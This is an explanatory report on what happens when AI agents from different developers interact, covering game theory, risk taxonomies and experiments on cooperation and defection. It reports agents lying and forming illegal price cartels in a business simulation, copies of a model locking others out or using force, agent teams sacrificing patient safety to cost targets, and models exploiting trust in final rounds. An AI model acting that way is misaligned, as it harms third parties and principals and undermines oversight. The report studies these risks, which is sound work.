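# What happens when AI agents from different developers interact: known outcomes and what evaluation would need to cover

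## Where agents from different developers meet, and what counts as an outcome

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps. It plans, acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment service, observes the result and continues. Companies sell agents that write software, answer customers' questions and shop. Several companies train the models inside these agents, and many people and firms use them, so agents with different makers and owners have begun to interact in markets, shared software and online services. These interactions can lead to trade that benefits everyone involved, but also to price fixing, sabotaged work or failures that no agent would have caused alone.

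### The parts of an agent

Every agent contains a language model, which produces text, including the commands that operate its tools. The company that trains the model is the developer. The scaffold is the prompts, memory, tools and control software that turn the model into an agent. The deployer, often a different company, puts the agent to work, and the agent acts on behalf of a principal, who may be someone else again. When a family asks a travel site's assistant to find a flight, the developer might be OpenAI, the deployer is the travel site and the principal is supposed to be the family, though the site's own interests may also influence what the assistant does.

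Two agents on the same model can act quite differently. Suppose one model runs on both sides of the sale of a used bicycle. The buyer's agent is told to pay at most $300 and the seller's agent to accept no less than $250, and neither knows the other's limit. Only one of them keeps notes on earlier sales. The buyer's agent can pay at once, but the seller's agent has to ask its owner before accepting. Even with identical scaffolds the two could diverge, because each agent works from its own conversation and a model usually chooses its words partly at random.

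Agents sold under different brands may run on the same model. Training a leading model costs so much that few companies can do it. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expected many agents to run on a small number of similar models with the same weaknesses.

### Where they meet, and how often

Agents meet inside one owner's team, on platforms that several owners share, and on the open internet, where neither side has to know anything about the other.

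An owner who runs a team of agents picks every model and can read every message. This is probably the most common setting, because coding tools already split a job among several worker agents. Outside coding, such teams are less common than the marketing suggests. In Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026*, three-quarters of enterprise leaders said they were adopting agents, but only a small minority had them in meaningful production, and large multi-agent systems were "rarer still". *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) also found deliberate coordination rare. But the software company Databricks recorded a 327% rise in multi-agent use over four months of 2025, according to a summary in Digitalisation World's *Enterprise AI*. The data came from more than 20,000 organisations, though a growth rate doesn't measure how many of them use such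 systems.

On a shared platform, each agent serves its own principal while the operator sets the rules. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic ran a one-week classified-ads marketplace for employees in its San Francisco office. VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that agents for 69 employees closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. The deals were real, but Anthropic's model, Claude, represented both buyer and seller in every one, so the experiment didn't involve agents from different developers.

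Moltbook, a social network whose members are all agents, has many registered accounts but little two-way interaction. *Form Without Function* (2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days in early 2026. It found that 91.4% of those who posted never returned to their own threads. Reciprocity, the degree to which interaction runs both ways, was 3.3%, compared with 22 to 60% on human networks. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found only about 185,000 active agents among more than 1.5 million registered accounts, and all the agents in that dataset used one framework, OpenClaw.

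Much of the automated traffic on the open internet comes from crawlers, programs that copy pages, so large traffic figures are easy to mistake for agent activity. More than half the traffic reaching sites on Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web pages, is now automated, and agents are the fastest-growing part of it, according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026). Training AI models accounted for 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on*. Fortune (2026) cited data from the security firm HUMAN in which traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew 7,851% in a year, while training crawlers still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic.

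Purchases give a better measure. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) put the agents' share at about one order in 6,150. *Agentic BFCM* (Forter, 2026), a live count from merchants in Forter's network, reported that agents placed 197 times as many orders as in the 2025 peak season. Both figures can be true if agents placed almost no orders in that season. But an agent that fills in a shop's checkout form is using a web page, which may have no agent behind it.

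Negotiation between agents with different owners is still unusual enough to make the news. In October 2026, Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms before sending its agents into such negotiations. Осипов (2026), in *AI Journey. ИИ-агенты впервые заключили сделку*, reported that a conference in Russia in November had announced the country's first cross-border deal between two agents, one Russian and one Indian. In December, Venkit, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Meet*, a research article from the software company Salesforce, described a personal assistant that contacts three car dealers' sales agents in "the near future". Google DeepMind (2026), in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, expected millions of interacting agents "soon". That is still a forecast, so most of what is known about how agents from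 different developers interact comes from experiments.

Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol in 2025. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes it as a set of shared conventions that let agents on different models and frameworks find one another, settle permissions, exchange structured messages and manage long tasks. Rival AI companies were working together on further protocols in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026). Such protocols help agents send messages that the recipient can process, but they don't determine whether the recipient then cooperates, cheats or refuses. Game theory provides terms for describing these outcomes.

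### Two small games

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the agents of two companies, A and B, maintain a shared software library. Each agent can do its share of the tedious testing (cooperate) or leave it to the other (defect). The numbers below measure how well each company does.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
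|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting either way, and so does B. Both defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 3, and this happens without either making a mistake or wishing the other harm. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. Mutual cooperation is better for both but is not an equilibrium, because either could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting.

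Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose that each round is followed by another with probability *p*, and that each agent cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. An agent that keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *p*). An agent that defects now gets 5 once and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating does at least as well when *p* is one half or more. At *p* = 0.9, the expected total is 30 for cooperating and 14 for defecting.

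Cooperation is then an equilibrium, but so is permanent defection, because nobody gains by cooperating alone with a partner that always defects. Cooperation through repetition also requires an agent to recognise its partner and remember what happened, which depends on the scaffold and the setting. An agent that has no memory, or that can't recognise its partners because their names keep changing, is in effect playing a single round every time.

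In a coordination game, the parties want the same outcome but can still fail to reach it. Two cars meeting on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and crash otherwise. Both conventions are equilibria, and the game favours neither. Hammond and colleagues tested a version of this with two copies of GPT-3.5, a long-outdated OpenAI model. They trained one on the American custom of moving right for an emergency vehicle and the other on the Indian custom of moving left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Each copy had learned a rule that works in its own country, so testing it only with drivers from that country would not have revealed the problem.

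These games are a baseline rather than a prediction, because they assume that players consistently pursue their payoffs, and a language model trained on human writing may not do so.

### What counts as an outcome

In this report, an outcome is everything an interaction produces for the agents' principals, for third parties and for the system they share, including who gets how much. This is broader than a payoff table, which records only what the players get.

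The bicycle sale shows why the last part matters. The buyer would pay up to $300 and the seller would take $250, so any price in between leaves both better off, with $50 of joint gain to divide. At $275 they split it evenly. At $299 the seller gains $49 and the buyer only $1, but both are still better off than without a deal. If each agent holds out for too much and the talks fail, they lose the whole $50.

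Project Deal produced a mildly lopsided outcome. VPNCentral reported that in the runs that mixed stronger and weaker Claude models, sellers with the stronger model, Opus, earned $2.68 more per item and buyers with it paid $2.45 less. Those advantages were more than a tenth of the average deal price of roughly $22. The people with weaker agents did not clearly notice their disadvantage.

Whether cooperation is a good outcome can depend on how it affects third parties. If the players in the prisoner's dilemma are two sellers instead of the two library companies, cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means undercutting. Mutual defection is bad for the sellers, but buyers benefit from the competition. If both sellers cooperate, they are colluding, which means cooperating in a way that harms others. A test that rewarded all cooperation would therefore reward price-fixing.

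Other outcomes appear only when agents share a system. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town and later cancels all but one. This is slightly more convenient for one user, but if everyone's assistant did it, restaurants would fill with reservations that would later be cancelled, and nobody could book. Agents can also destabilize a system by reacting to each other. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon responded to each other's prices until both priced a biology textbook at $24 million. That case was harmless, but a worse outcome is collapse, in which agents that draw on a shared resource, such as fish in a lake, use it up.

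### Three failure modes and seven risk factors

The broadest attempt to classify the bad outcomes is the report by Hammond and colleagues, which 44 researchers wrote for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds work on cooperation among AI systems. They sort outcomes by whether the agents ought to cooperate and whether the agents have the same goals. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite a shared goal, as with the two drivers. Conflict is a failure to cooperate between agents whose goals differ. Collusion is cooperation between agents that people wanted to compete.

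Their definition of conflict is broader than the everyday one. It covers any outcome among agents with partly opposed goals that could be improved for at least one agent without making another worse off. Mutual defection, where each agent gets 1, counts as conflict, and so does the bicycle that goes unsold. They expect miscoordination to shrink as models get better at communicating, except where agents must decide in a split second or messages cost too much. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, which come from the agents' goals and may get worse as agents become more capable.

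Seven risk factors describe how the failures come about, largely regardless of what the agents want.

| Risk factor | How it leads to failure | Illustration from Hammond and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something that another does not, and may gain by hiding it | A buyer who cannot check a used car's condition refuses to buy a good one |
| Network effects | Small changes in agents or their connections alter the whole group's behaviour | After eight AI rewrites of news articles, correct answers about their content fell from about 96% to under 60% |
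| Selection pressures | Training, competition and users' choices favour harmful traits | Rewarding agents for beating rivals may favour spite |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another in a runaway loop | Trading algorithms contributed to the 2010 crash, when US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or use binding ones as threats | Rivals who cannot commit to a peaceful agreement end up in a costly conflict |
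| Emergent agency | A group gains abilities or goals that no member has | Several models, each safe alone, together get round safeguards |
| Multi-agent security | Links between agents open new routes for attack | A compromised agent forwards malicious instructions to the next |

The paper describes these factors as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. A single conflict may start with private information, escalate as each side reacts to the other, and continue because neither can make a credible promise.

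By its own account, the report "almost entirely" neglects the benefits of many agents working together. A tester who worked only from this list could count price-fixing and deadlock but not useful deals, so they couldn't tell whether a safeguard that prevents collusion also prevents such deals.

The report's definition of conflict can also exclude lopsided results. In the prisoner's dilemma, the outcome in which one side gets 5 and the other 0 does not count as a conflict, because no alternative helps the loser without leaving the winner worse off. Hammond and colleagues raise inequality between the users of strong and weak agents, but as an ethical implication, outside the three failure modes.

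A taxonomy also doesn't show how likely each outcome is. When this one appeared in February 2025, most of the dynamics in it had not yet emerged, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, and many of its illustrations come from small experiments, older models or markets without language models. Two agents might strike a fair bargain, fix a price or deadlock, depending on their models, scaffolds, instructions and memory, the rules of the environment, and who else is present. This leaves open which conditions lead to which outcome, and how anyone could predict it.

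## Why testing each agent alone does not predict what a mixture will do

Testing each agent by itself, or with copies of itself, and averaging the results can badly mispredict what a mixed group will do. This can happen even when there are only two kinds of agent and both follow a simple, known rule. Averaging is the prediction method that takes the least work, and developers already run many of the tests it needs.

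### A ten-round example

Suppose agents on two models play the prisoner's dilemma from the shared-library example for ten rounds. Agents on the first model play tit-for-tat, which means they cooperate in the first round and then copy their partner's previous move. Agents on the second model always defect. Each agent's total payoff depends on its partner.

| | With a tit-for-tat partner | With a constant defector |
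|---|---|---|
| A tit-for-tat agent earns | 30 | 9 |
| A constant defector earns | 14 | 10 |

Two tit-for-tat agents cooperate throughout and get 3 each in every round. Two defectors get 1 each in every round. In a mixed pair, the tit-for-tat agent gets 0 in the first round and the defector gets 5. The tit-for-tat agent then defects as well, and both get 1 in each of the other nine rounds.

In self-play, where a model meets only copies of itself, the two models average 30 and 10. In a large population split evenly between them, if agents meet in random pairs, half of the pairs are mixed and the four totals in the table are equally common, so the average is 15.75. Predicting the midpoint of the two self-play averages would give 20.

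The difference of −4.25 is a composition effect, which is the result of a mixed population minus the share-weighted average of the results of the matching uniform populations. A mixed population has agents running on different models, and each uniform population runs on just one of those models. If a share *x* of the agents play tit-for-tat, the effect is −17*x*(1 − *x*), so it is largest when the shares are equal. The tester couldn't have calculated it from self-play because it depends on the 9 and the 14, which appear only when different models meet (cross-play).

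Mixing agents can also have only a small effect beyond what their separate results suggest. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports that teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok agent among o4-mini agents scored in between, so averaging the two scores would have been a reasonable guess. This evidence is preliminary and covers only one pair of models. Older game-playing programs did much worse with unfamiliar partners than with copies of themselves.

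A mixed group can do better than a uniform one, because copies of one model tend to make the same choice. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents running the same model gave their separate lines of work in a code project the same name. In the traffic game in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), groups of people and agents had lower collective costs than groups of agents alone. But when agents made up a large share of a mixed group, they had higher costs than the people did.

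Agents can also get the same score in self-play but behave very differently with agents unlike themselves. Agents that always cooperate score 30 with their copies, as tit-for-tat agents do, no matter how often the test is repeated. But a defector scores 14 against a tit-for-tat agent and 50 against one that always cooperates.

The best strategy depends on the partner, so a developer can't solve this by training the best one. Against a constant defector, an agent does best by always defecting, which scores 10. Against tit-for-tat, it does best by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last, which scores 32. Against an unconditional cooperator, it does best by defecting every time. An agent that meets an unfamiliar partner has to guess which of these it is facing, and its first moves may change what the partner does next.

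### Where copying success leads

People who see another agent doing better may switch to it, which changes the mixture. In the ten-round example, tit-for-tat agents earn 9 + 21*x* on average and defectors earn 10 + 4*x*, so tit-for-tat earns more only when *x* is above 1/17, or about 5.9%. If users switch to whichever agent earns more, a population that starts with 7% tit-for-tat agents moves towards full cooperation and an average payoff of 30, while one with the same strategies and rules that starts with 5% moves towards universal defection and an average payoff of 10.

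Both end points are equilibria, and each one's basin of attraction is the set of starting mixtures that lead to it. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) applies the same idea to a single player's beliefs. The basin for constant defection is the range of beliefs about the partner for which always defecting yields a higher payoff than cooperating until the partner defects.

The size of the basin depends on how long the agents interact. For *n* rounds, the threshold is 1/(2*n* − 3), which is one third for three rounds and about half a percent for a hundred. In a two-round game, tit-for-tat never earns more. Evaluators who test agents in long interactions could therefore wrongly expect cooperation to spread in a market where most encounters are short.

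Full cooperation may not last either. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) explains that tit-for-tat populations resist defectors, but unconditional cooperators can spread among them in some situations. In the ten-round game, both strategies earn the same as long as nobody defects, so unconditional cooperators can multiply by chance even when agents copy successful strategies. Records of the population would show perfect cooperation during this growth, but once unconditional cooperators exceed four-ninths of the population, a lone defector earns more than its neighbours.

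Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, looked for such thresholds in strategies that language models wrote. They asked three models for collective and selfish strategies, had each model turn its own into code, and ran the code in groups of up to 256. One game was a public goods game, in which all contributions are doubled and divided equally among the group, including those who gave nothing. For two of the models, the group's total earnings collapsed once the share of collective strategies was down to around 40%, rather than falling steadily as selfish strategies replaced collective ones.

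Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who copied the model and attitude of more successful users. They scored welfare from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best. In the public goods game, welfare settled at 65% when agents played in groups of four and at 4% in groups of 64. In a game about a shared natural resource, it settled at 91% in groups of four and 15% in groups of 64. A test with only four agents would have missed most of the fall in welfare. The games were simple, with two possible actions and no communication, and the simulated users had no brand loyalty or switching costs. The results show that copying successful users can drastically reduce welfare in a large group, but they don't predict how fast that would happen in a real market.

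### Agents that respond to one another

The strategies discussed so far are fixed rules. A language model also reads what other agents write and may change its judgement in response, so even copies of one model can behave differently in a group than alone.

Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, had a small model decide whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts. Two of the alerts differed only in whether one minor record had arrived. Alone, the model was almost equally likely to dismiss either, with a gap of 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. In groups of twelve agents that remembered their recent partners' choices, the gap grew to 0.28 and reversed, so the groups more often dismissed the alert that the model alone was less likely to dismiss.

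The experiment shows how much a detail of the scaffold can matter. When the agents' memories also held their partners' reasons, the gap between the two alerts almost disappeared. Someone who knew the model perfectly but not the memory settings couldn't have predicted the group's behaviour. The experiment doesn't show that agents conform by nature, because the instructions rewarded them for matching their partners.

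Some group tendencies seem to carry over from uniform to mixed populations. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that repeatedly scored the same items gave increasingly similar scores and became less likely to change them. This happened both in groups running a single model and in 16 setups that combined models. A tester could reasonably expect a new mixture to converge, but could not know in advance which answer it would converge on.

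### Updates and training that outsiders cannot see

Even an accurate test of a mixture goes out of date. Each developer updates its models on its own schedule, and deployers change prompts and tools in between. If four developers each release a new model twice a year, the mixture changes eight times a year, even if the prompts and tools stay the same.

A model update can greatly change how agents work together. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game in a shared code store for 12 hours. In the largest groups, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, but got few of them into the common version, often because the changes conflicted. Agents on the later Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of theirs in, mainly by staying out of one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and completed most of their changes. These models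 all come from one company. Models from different companies also differ in how readily they cooperate, and their developers can't compare training methods before the agents interact.

Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026) that outsiders know little about that training. Public information covers only the training of subagents, which take orders from a coordinating agent, and Anderson has to guess whether Anthropic's methods resemble OpenAI's. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, contain almost no tests of agents interacting. The main exception is Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses.

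That simulation also shows why the missing information matters. Claude lied to others and formed illegal cartels, which Anthropic traced to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. Anderson reports that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. A rival developer could not have anticipated either change, although both affected how Claude would treat that rival's agents.

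### Counting the mixtures

There are too many possible mixtures to test every one. Suppose ten places are to be filled by agents running on four models. If the places are interchangeable, as in a crowd of similar buyers, only the number of agents on each model matters, and there are 13!/(10! × 3!), or 286, possible mixtures. If the places are ten distinct roles, such as buyer, seller and auditor, each role can go to any of the four models, which gives 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, assignments. Running each assignment once, one after another, would take about 120 years at an hour per run.

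Those counts cover only the choice of model. If each agent can also have one of two instructions, each place has eight possible variants. That gives 19,448 mixtures if the places are interchangeable and more than a billion if each has a distinct role. Varying the tools, payoffs and durations multiplies the total again.

Results can sometimes be predicted even when there are many possible mixtures. In the ten-round example, four numbers were enough to calculate the result of every mixture. Four models form only ten kinds of pair, including each model with itself. If agents meet only in pairs and follow fixed strategies, testing those ten pairs is enough to predict the results of all 286 mixtures. Pair tests are not enough when an agent's behaviour depends on the whole group, for example because it follows the majority, or when a shared resource collapses at a threshold.

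Even then, forecasts can work if they draw on data about how the agents interact. Magistrali and Shani used logs of ordinary exchanges among twelve agents to predict how often the group would dismiss an alert after two, four or five members were replaced with agents that always dismissed. The forecasts were off by less than 0.01. *Physics of Agents* (2026) fitted simple rules of mutual influence to a group of 64 agents, some running an OpenAI model and others a DeepSeek model. The rules predicted the agents' next answers to new questions with about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

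Both results suggest that a modest amount of interaction data can replace a very large number of trials, if testers choose well which interactions to observe. Neither shows that anyone can forecast how agents from an untested combination of developers will behave, because Magistrali and Shani used one small model throughout, and *Physics of Agents* used the same network of agents for fitting and testing.

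### Other agents as part of the environment

Developers mostly test agents alone. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) traces this habit to how researchers build AI. Models learn from fixed collections of text, fixed measures of what people prefer, and benchmarks that stay the same however the model behaves. This approach assumes that other agents are part of the environment and, however complicated, don't respond to the new model's arrival.

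In the standard mathematics of learning by trial and reward, *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that situation *s*′ follows when the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*. The mathematics assumes that *P* stays fixed while the agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward. Once other agents adapt to that policy, *P* depends on it, and the agent is no longer solving the problem it trained on.

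Suppose a buying agent learns from old sales that sellers accept 80% of the asking price, so it always offers that. Sellers notice and raise their asking prices by a quarter. The agent still offers 80%, as it did in testing, but that now equals the original asking price. Trivedi and colleagues call this self-undermining. The more a policy exploits a pattern in other agents' behaviour, the more reason those agents have to change that behaviour. The paper's proof assumes that these changes hurt the agent, and by more than it gains directly from the exploitation. It shows that better test results can go with worse results in use, but not how often this happens.

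Trivedi and colleagues give several reasons why training an agent to predict how others will respond isn't enough. Nobody has data on how people and agents will react to a system that doesn't exist yet. Others may also respond to the prediction itself, as traders do when they learn of a forecast. And there are too many combinations to model without again treating most agents as fixed. The successful forecasts above don't refute this, because the agents in those experiments didn't know about the forecasts, so they couldn't exploit them.

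Competition won't necessarily solve the problem by leading people to abandon agents that can't cooperate. Trivedi and colleagues argue that selection favours cooperation only under certain conditions, including repeated dealings with recognisable partners, which AI agents often lack.

### Would well-aligned agents be enough?

One objection is that interaction would be harmless if each agent were aligned with its principal, meaning that it pursues what the principal actually wants. People already hire lawyers and brokers to deal with strangers, and most of those dealings go well. Deadlock and sabotage hurt principals, so capable aligned agents would avoid them by exchanging information and making binding agreements. On this view, an agent that gets its principal into a ruinous fight was not aligned.

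The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma go to the principals, so an agent that serves its principal faithfully still has an incentive to defect. Loyalty could also lead two agents negotiating the sale of a bicycle to hold out until the sale fails, or two shops' agents to fix prices.

A developer could define alignment more broadly, so that an agent also gives weight to the people on the other side. It is difficult to decide how much weight, because few people would choose an agent that gives away their money. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, discusses how to balance helpfulness to the model's principals, who are Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models and their users. The other party in a negotiation isn't one of these principals.

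Agents can also fail when they share the same goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) had agents write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but meeting both requirements was impossible. The study compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all on the same model and with no conflicting goals.

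With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model on another task, so neither its capability nor its result on one task predicted how its teams would do on the next. The two targets conflicted by design, so the teams were choosing to save money at the expense of patients rather than simply writing bad code.

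Srinivasan and colleagues found much of the explanation in the transcripts, where programmers in a team were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe and often treated harm they noticed as outside their task. Reviewing one another's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to give one programmer authority over the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down what safety required. The models stayed the same, so the improvement came from the organisation. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 12 tasks and five models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

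The objection is still partly right, because many failures between agents are ordinary mistakes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists six ways groups of agents inside one organisation fail. It doesn't sort them by whether better individual agents would help, but the mechanism of each failure suggests whether they would.

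| Failure | What happens | Would better individual agents remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading errors | One agent's mistake passes to others, which build on it | Largely, because agents would make fewer mistakes and catch more |
| Poor communication | Agents misread messages, lose information or talk in circles | Largely |
| Wrong assumptions about others | An agent misjudges what another knows or wants | Partly, because a stranger may hide its goals |
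| Conformity | Agents repeat one another's errors instead of judging independently | Partly, because agreement is often good evidence |
| Monoculture | Agents on similar models fail on the same input | Only if the shared model has no serious weakness |
| Mixed motives | Each agent pursues its own objective sensibly and all end up worse off | No |

Anthropic found large improvements in some failures that depend on judgement. When one of four sources lied more and more often, agents on Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while agents on Sonnet models fell to 62%. In another test, a single agent with all the evidence was nearly always right. When each member of a group held a different piece of that evidence, groups on Mythos 5 found the right answer in about 85% of cases and groups on other models in 17 to 36%.

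Agents with better judgement can also end a conflict that their principals' instructions created. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without mentioning the other copies. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent locked out the others or the conflict never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although some of those agents first used force and then reversed it. These truces were between copies of one model, which probably recognise a reasonable offer in the same way, whereas agents from different developers might not.

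When incentives cause the harm, changing the rules may reduce it more than changing the agents. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested leading models in 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on simple games. The models reached the best outcome for the group in 61% of cases, and changing the rules improved outcomes by up to 31%.

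## How models from different developers cooperate or defect

Models from different developers cooperate at very different rates in the small games researchers use to compare them. But two models from the same developer can differ just as much, and rewording the game can turn a model that almost always defects into one that mostly cooperates. An agent's developer is therefore a weak predictor of how it will treat another company's agents.

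### Twenty-five models in the same games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games from experimental economics, in 51,906 trials. Most games lasted ten rounds. In each round, the model read the rules, the full history and the total number of rounds, then chose an option. The options had neutral labels such as J and F, so that words like "cooperate" wouldn't influence the model.

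Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

The models were much more alike in other games. Their coordination scores all fell between 0.62 and 0.85, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.06. The coefficient was 0.11 for strategic depth, the number of steps a player reasons through about what others will choose. A deployer who compared models on strategic skill alone would learn little about how readily they cooperate.

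Affonso concludes that the developer is the strongest predictor of cooperation, but the published rates support this only modestly. Cooperation rates average 60% for Anthropic's models, 35% for Google's and 30% for OpenAI's. Yet they range from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's models and from 1.5% to 53.7% among OpenAI's. Grouping the 25 models by developer accounts for about 40% of the variance in their rates. With seven groups and so few models, assigning the models at random to groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average.

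### Unequal opponents

The study had two parts. In one, 16 mostly cheaper models played one another, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with five trials for each combination of game and opponent. In the other, nine frontier models, the most capable and expensive ones, played only fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination. GPT-5 Nano was among the 16 and Opus 4.6 among the nine, so the two models in the headline comparison faced different sets of opponents.

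Most of the 13 fixed strategies in the prisoner's dilemma reward cooperation, so a model that reciprocates gets many chances to cooperate. Opponents had cooperated in 72% of the rounds before Opus 4.6's choices, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper Anthropic model, and 31% for GPT-5 Nano. The models caused some of this difference themselves, because defecting provokes opponents to defect.

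Affonso also reports how each model responded to its partner's last move, which allows a rough correction. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after cooperation and 4.5% after defection. If its opponents had cooperated half the time, it would have cooperated in about 49% of rounds after the first, and Haiku 4.5 in about 37%. The gap between these two Claude models would shrink from 32 percentage points to 12. GPT-5 Nano would stay below 2%, because it defected whatever its partner did. The contrast between the two extremes is therefore real, though smaller than the headline figures. Much of the apparent gap between Anthropic's cheap and expensive models, however, may come from the study's design.

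The part of the study a model was in accounts for 36% of the variance in cooperation, almost as much as its developer does. The frontier models are also larger, so these data can't separate the effect of the opponents from the effect of the models themselves.

The trial counts are also inconsistent. Affonso planned 54,560 trials for the 16 cheaper models, which is more than the total for the whole study. The counts for those 16 models sum to 47,969, which is 12% below the plan. Affonso excluded unreadable answers, but they made up less than 1% and can't explain the shortfall. The counts for the nine frontier models sum to 3,937, compared with about 3,300 planned. Each frontier model's cooperation rate is based on only 56 to 90 trials. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, which cooperated 35.7% of the time, the 95% confidence interval is 26% to 46%.

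### Responses to a partner, and the last round

Affonso sorted the models by how often they cooperated after a partner's cooperation and after its defection.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Affonso's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | Moderate reciprocator |
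| GPT-5.3 | 34.0% | 1.8% | Weak reciprocator |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | Anti-reciprocator |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |

The 0.3% figure doesn't establish that Gemini 3 Flash is a "grudge-holder". Affonso compares the model to a strategy that defects forever after a single defection, but the figure covers only the round immediately after a defection, when a tit-for-tat player would defect too. To tell the two strategies apart, a tester would have to check whether Gemini resumes cooperating after its partner does. The difference could be large in practice, because one garbled message could permanently end cooperation with a true grudge-holder.

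Models that respond to their partners in similar ways behave differently in the last round of a game. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so a player who cares only about its payoff should defect. If both players expect this, they should also defect in the round before, and the same reasoning runs back to the first round. Game theorists call this backward induction. People don't follow it fully, and typically cooperate in 10 to 20% of final rounds.

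Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9% of tenth and final rounds, about as often as in the ninth. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54.1% in the ninth round to zero in the tenth, and GPT-4.1's fell from 47.1% to 1.5%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from Anthropic, fell from 60.9% to 32.2%.

Affonso suggests that some Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, while the Gemini 3 models build up trust and then exploit it. Affonso also accepts the simpler possibility that the Claude models don't apply backward induction to this choice. Either way, a test that hides which round is the last could miss Gemini 3 Pro's sudden defection, which a partner would then discover only at the end of a real contract.

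### Changes between versions

Cooperation fell across three generations of OpenAI's small models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. It rose across three generations of Google's Flash models, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3. OpenAI's model cooperated more in the oldest pair, but that ranking had reversed two generations later. All six models were in the part of the study where models played one another, so this comparison is sounder than the headline one.

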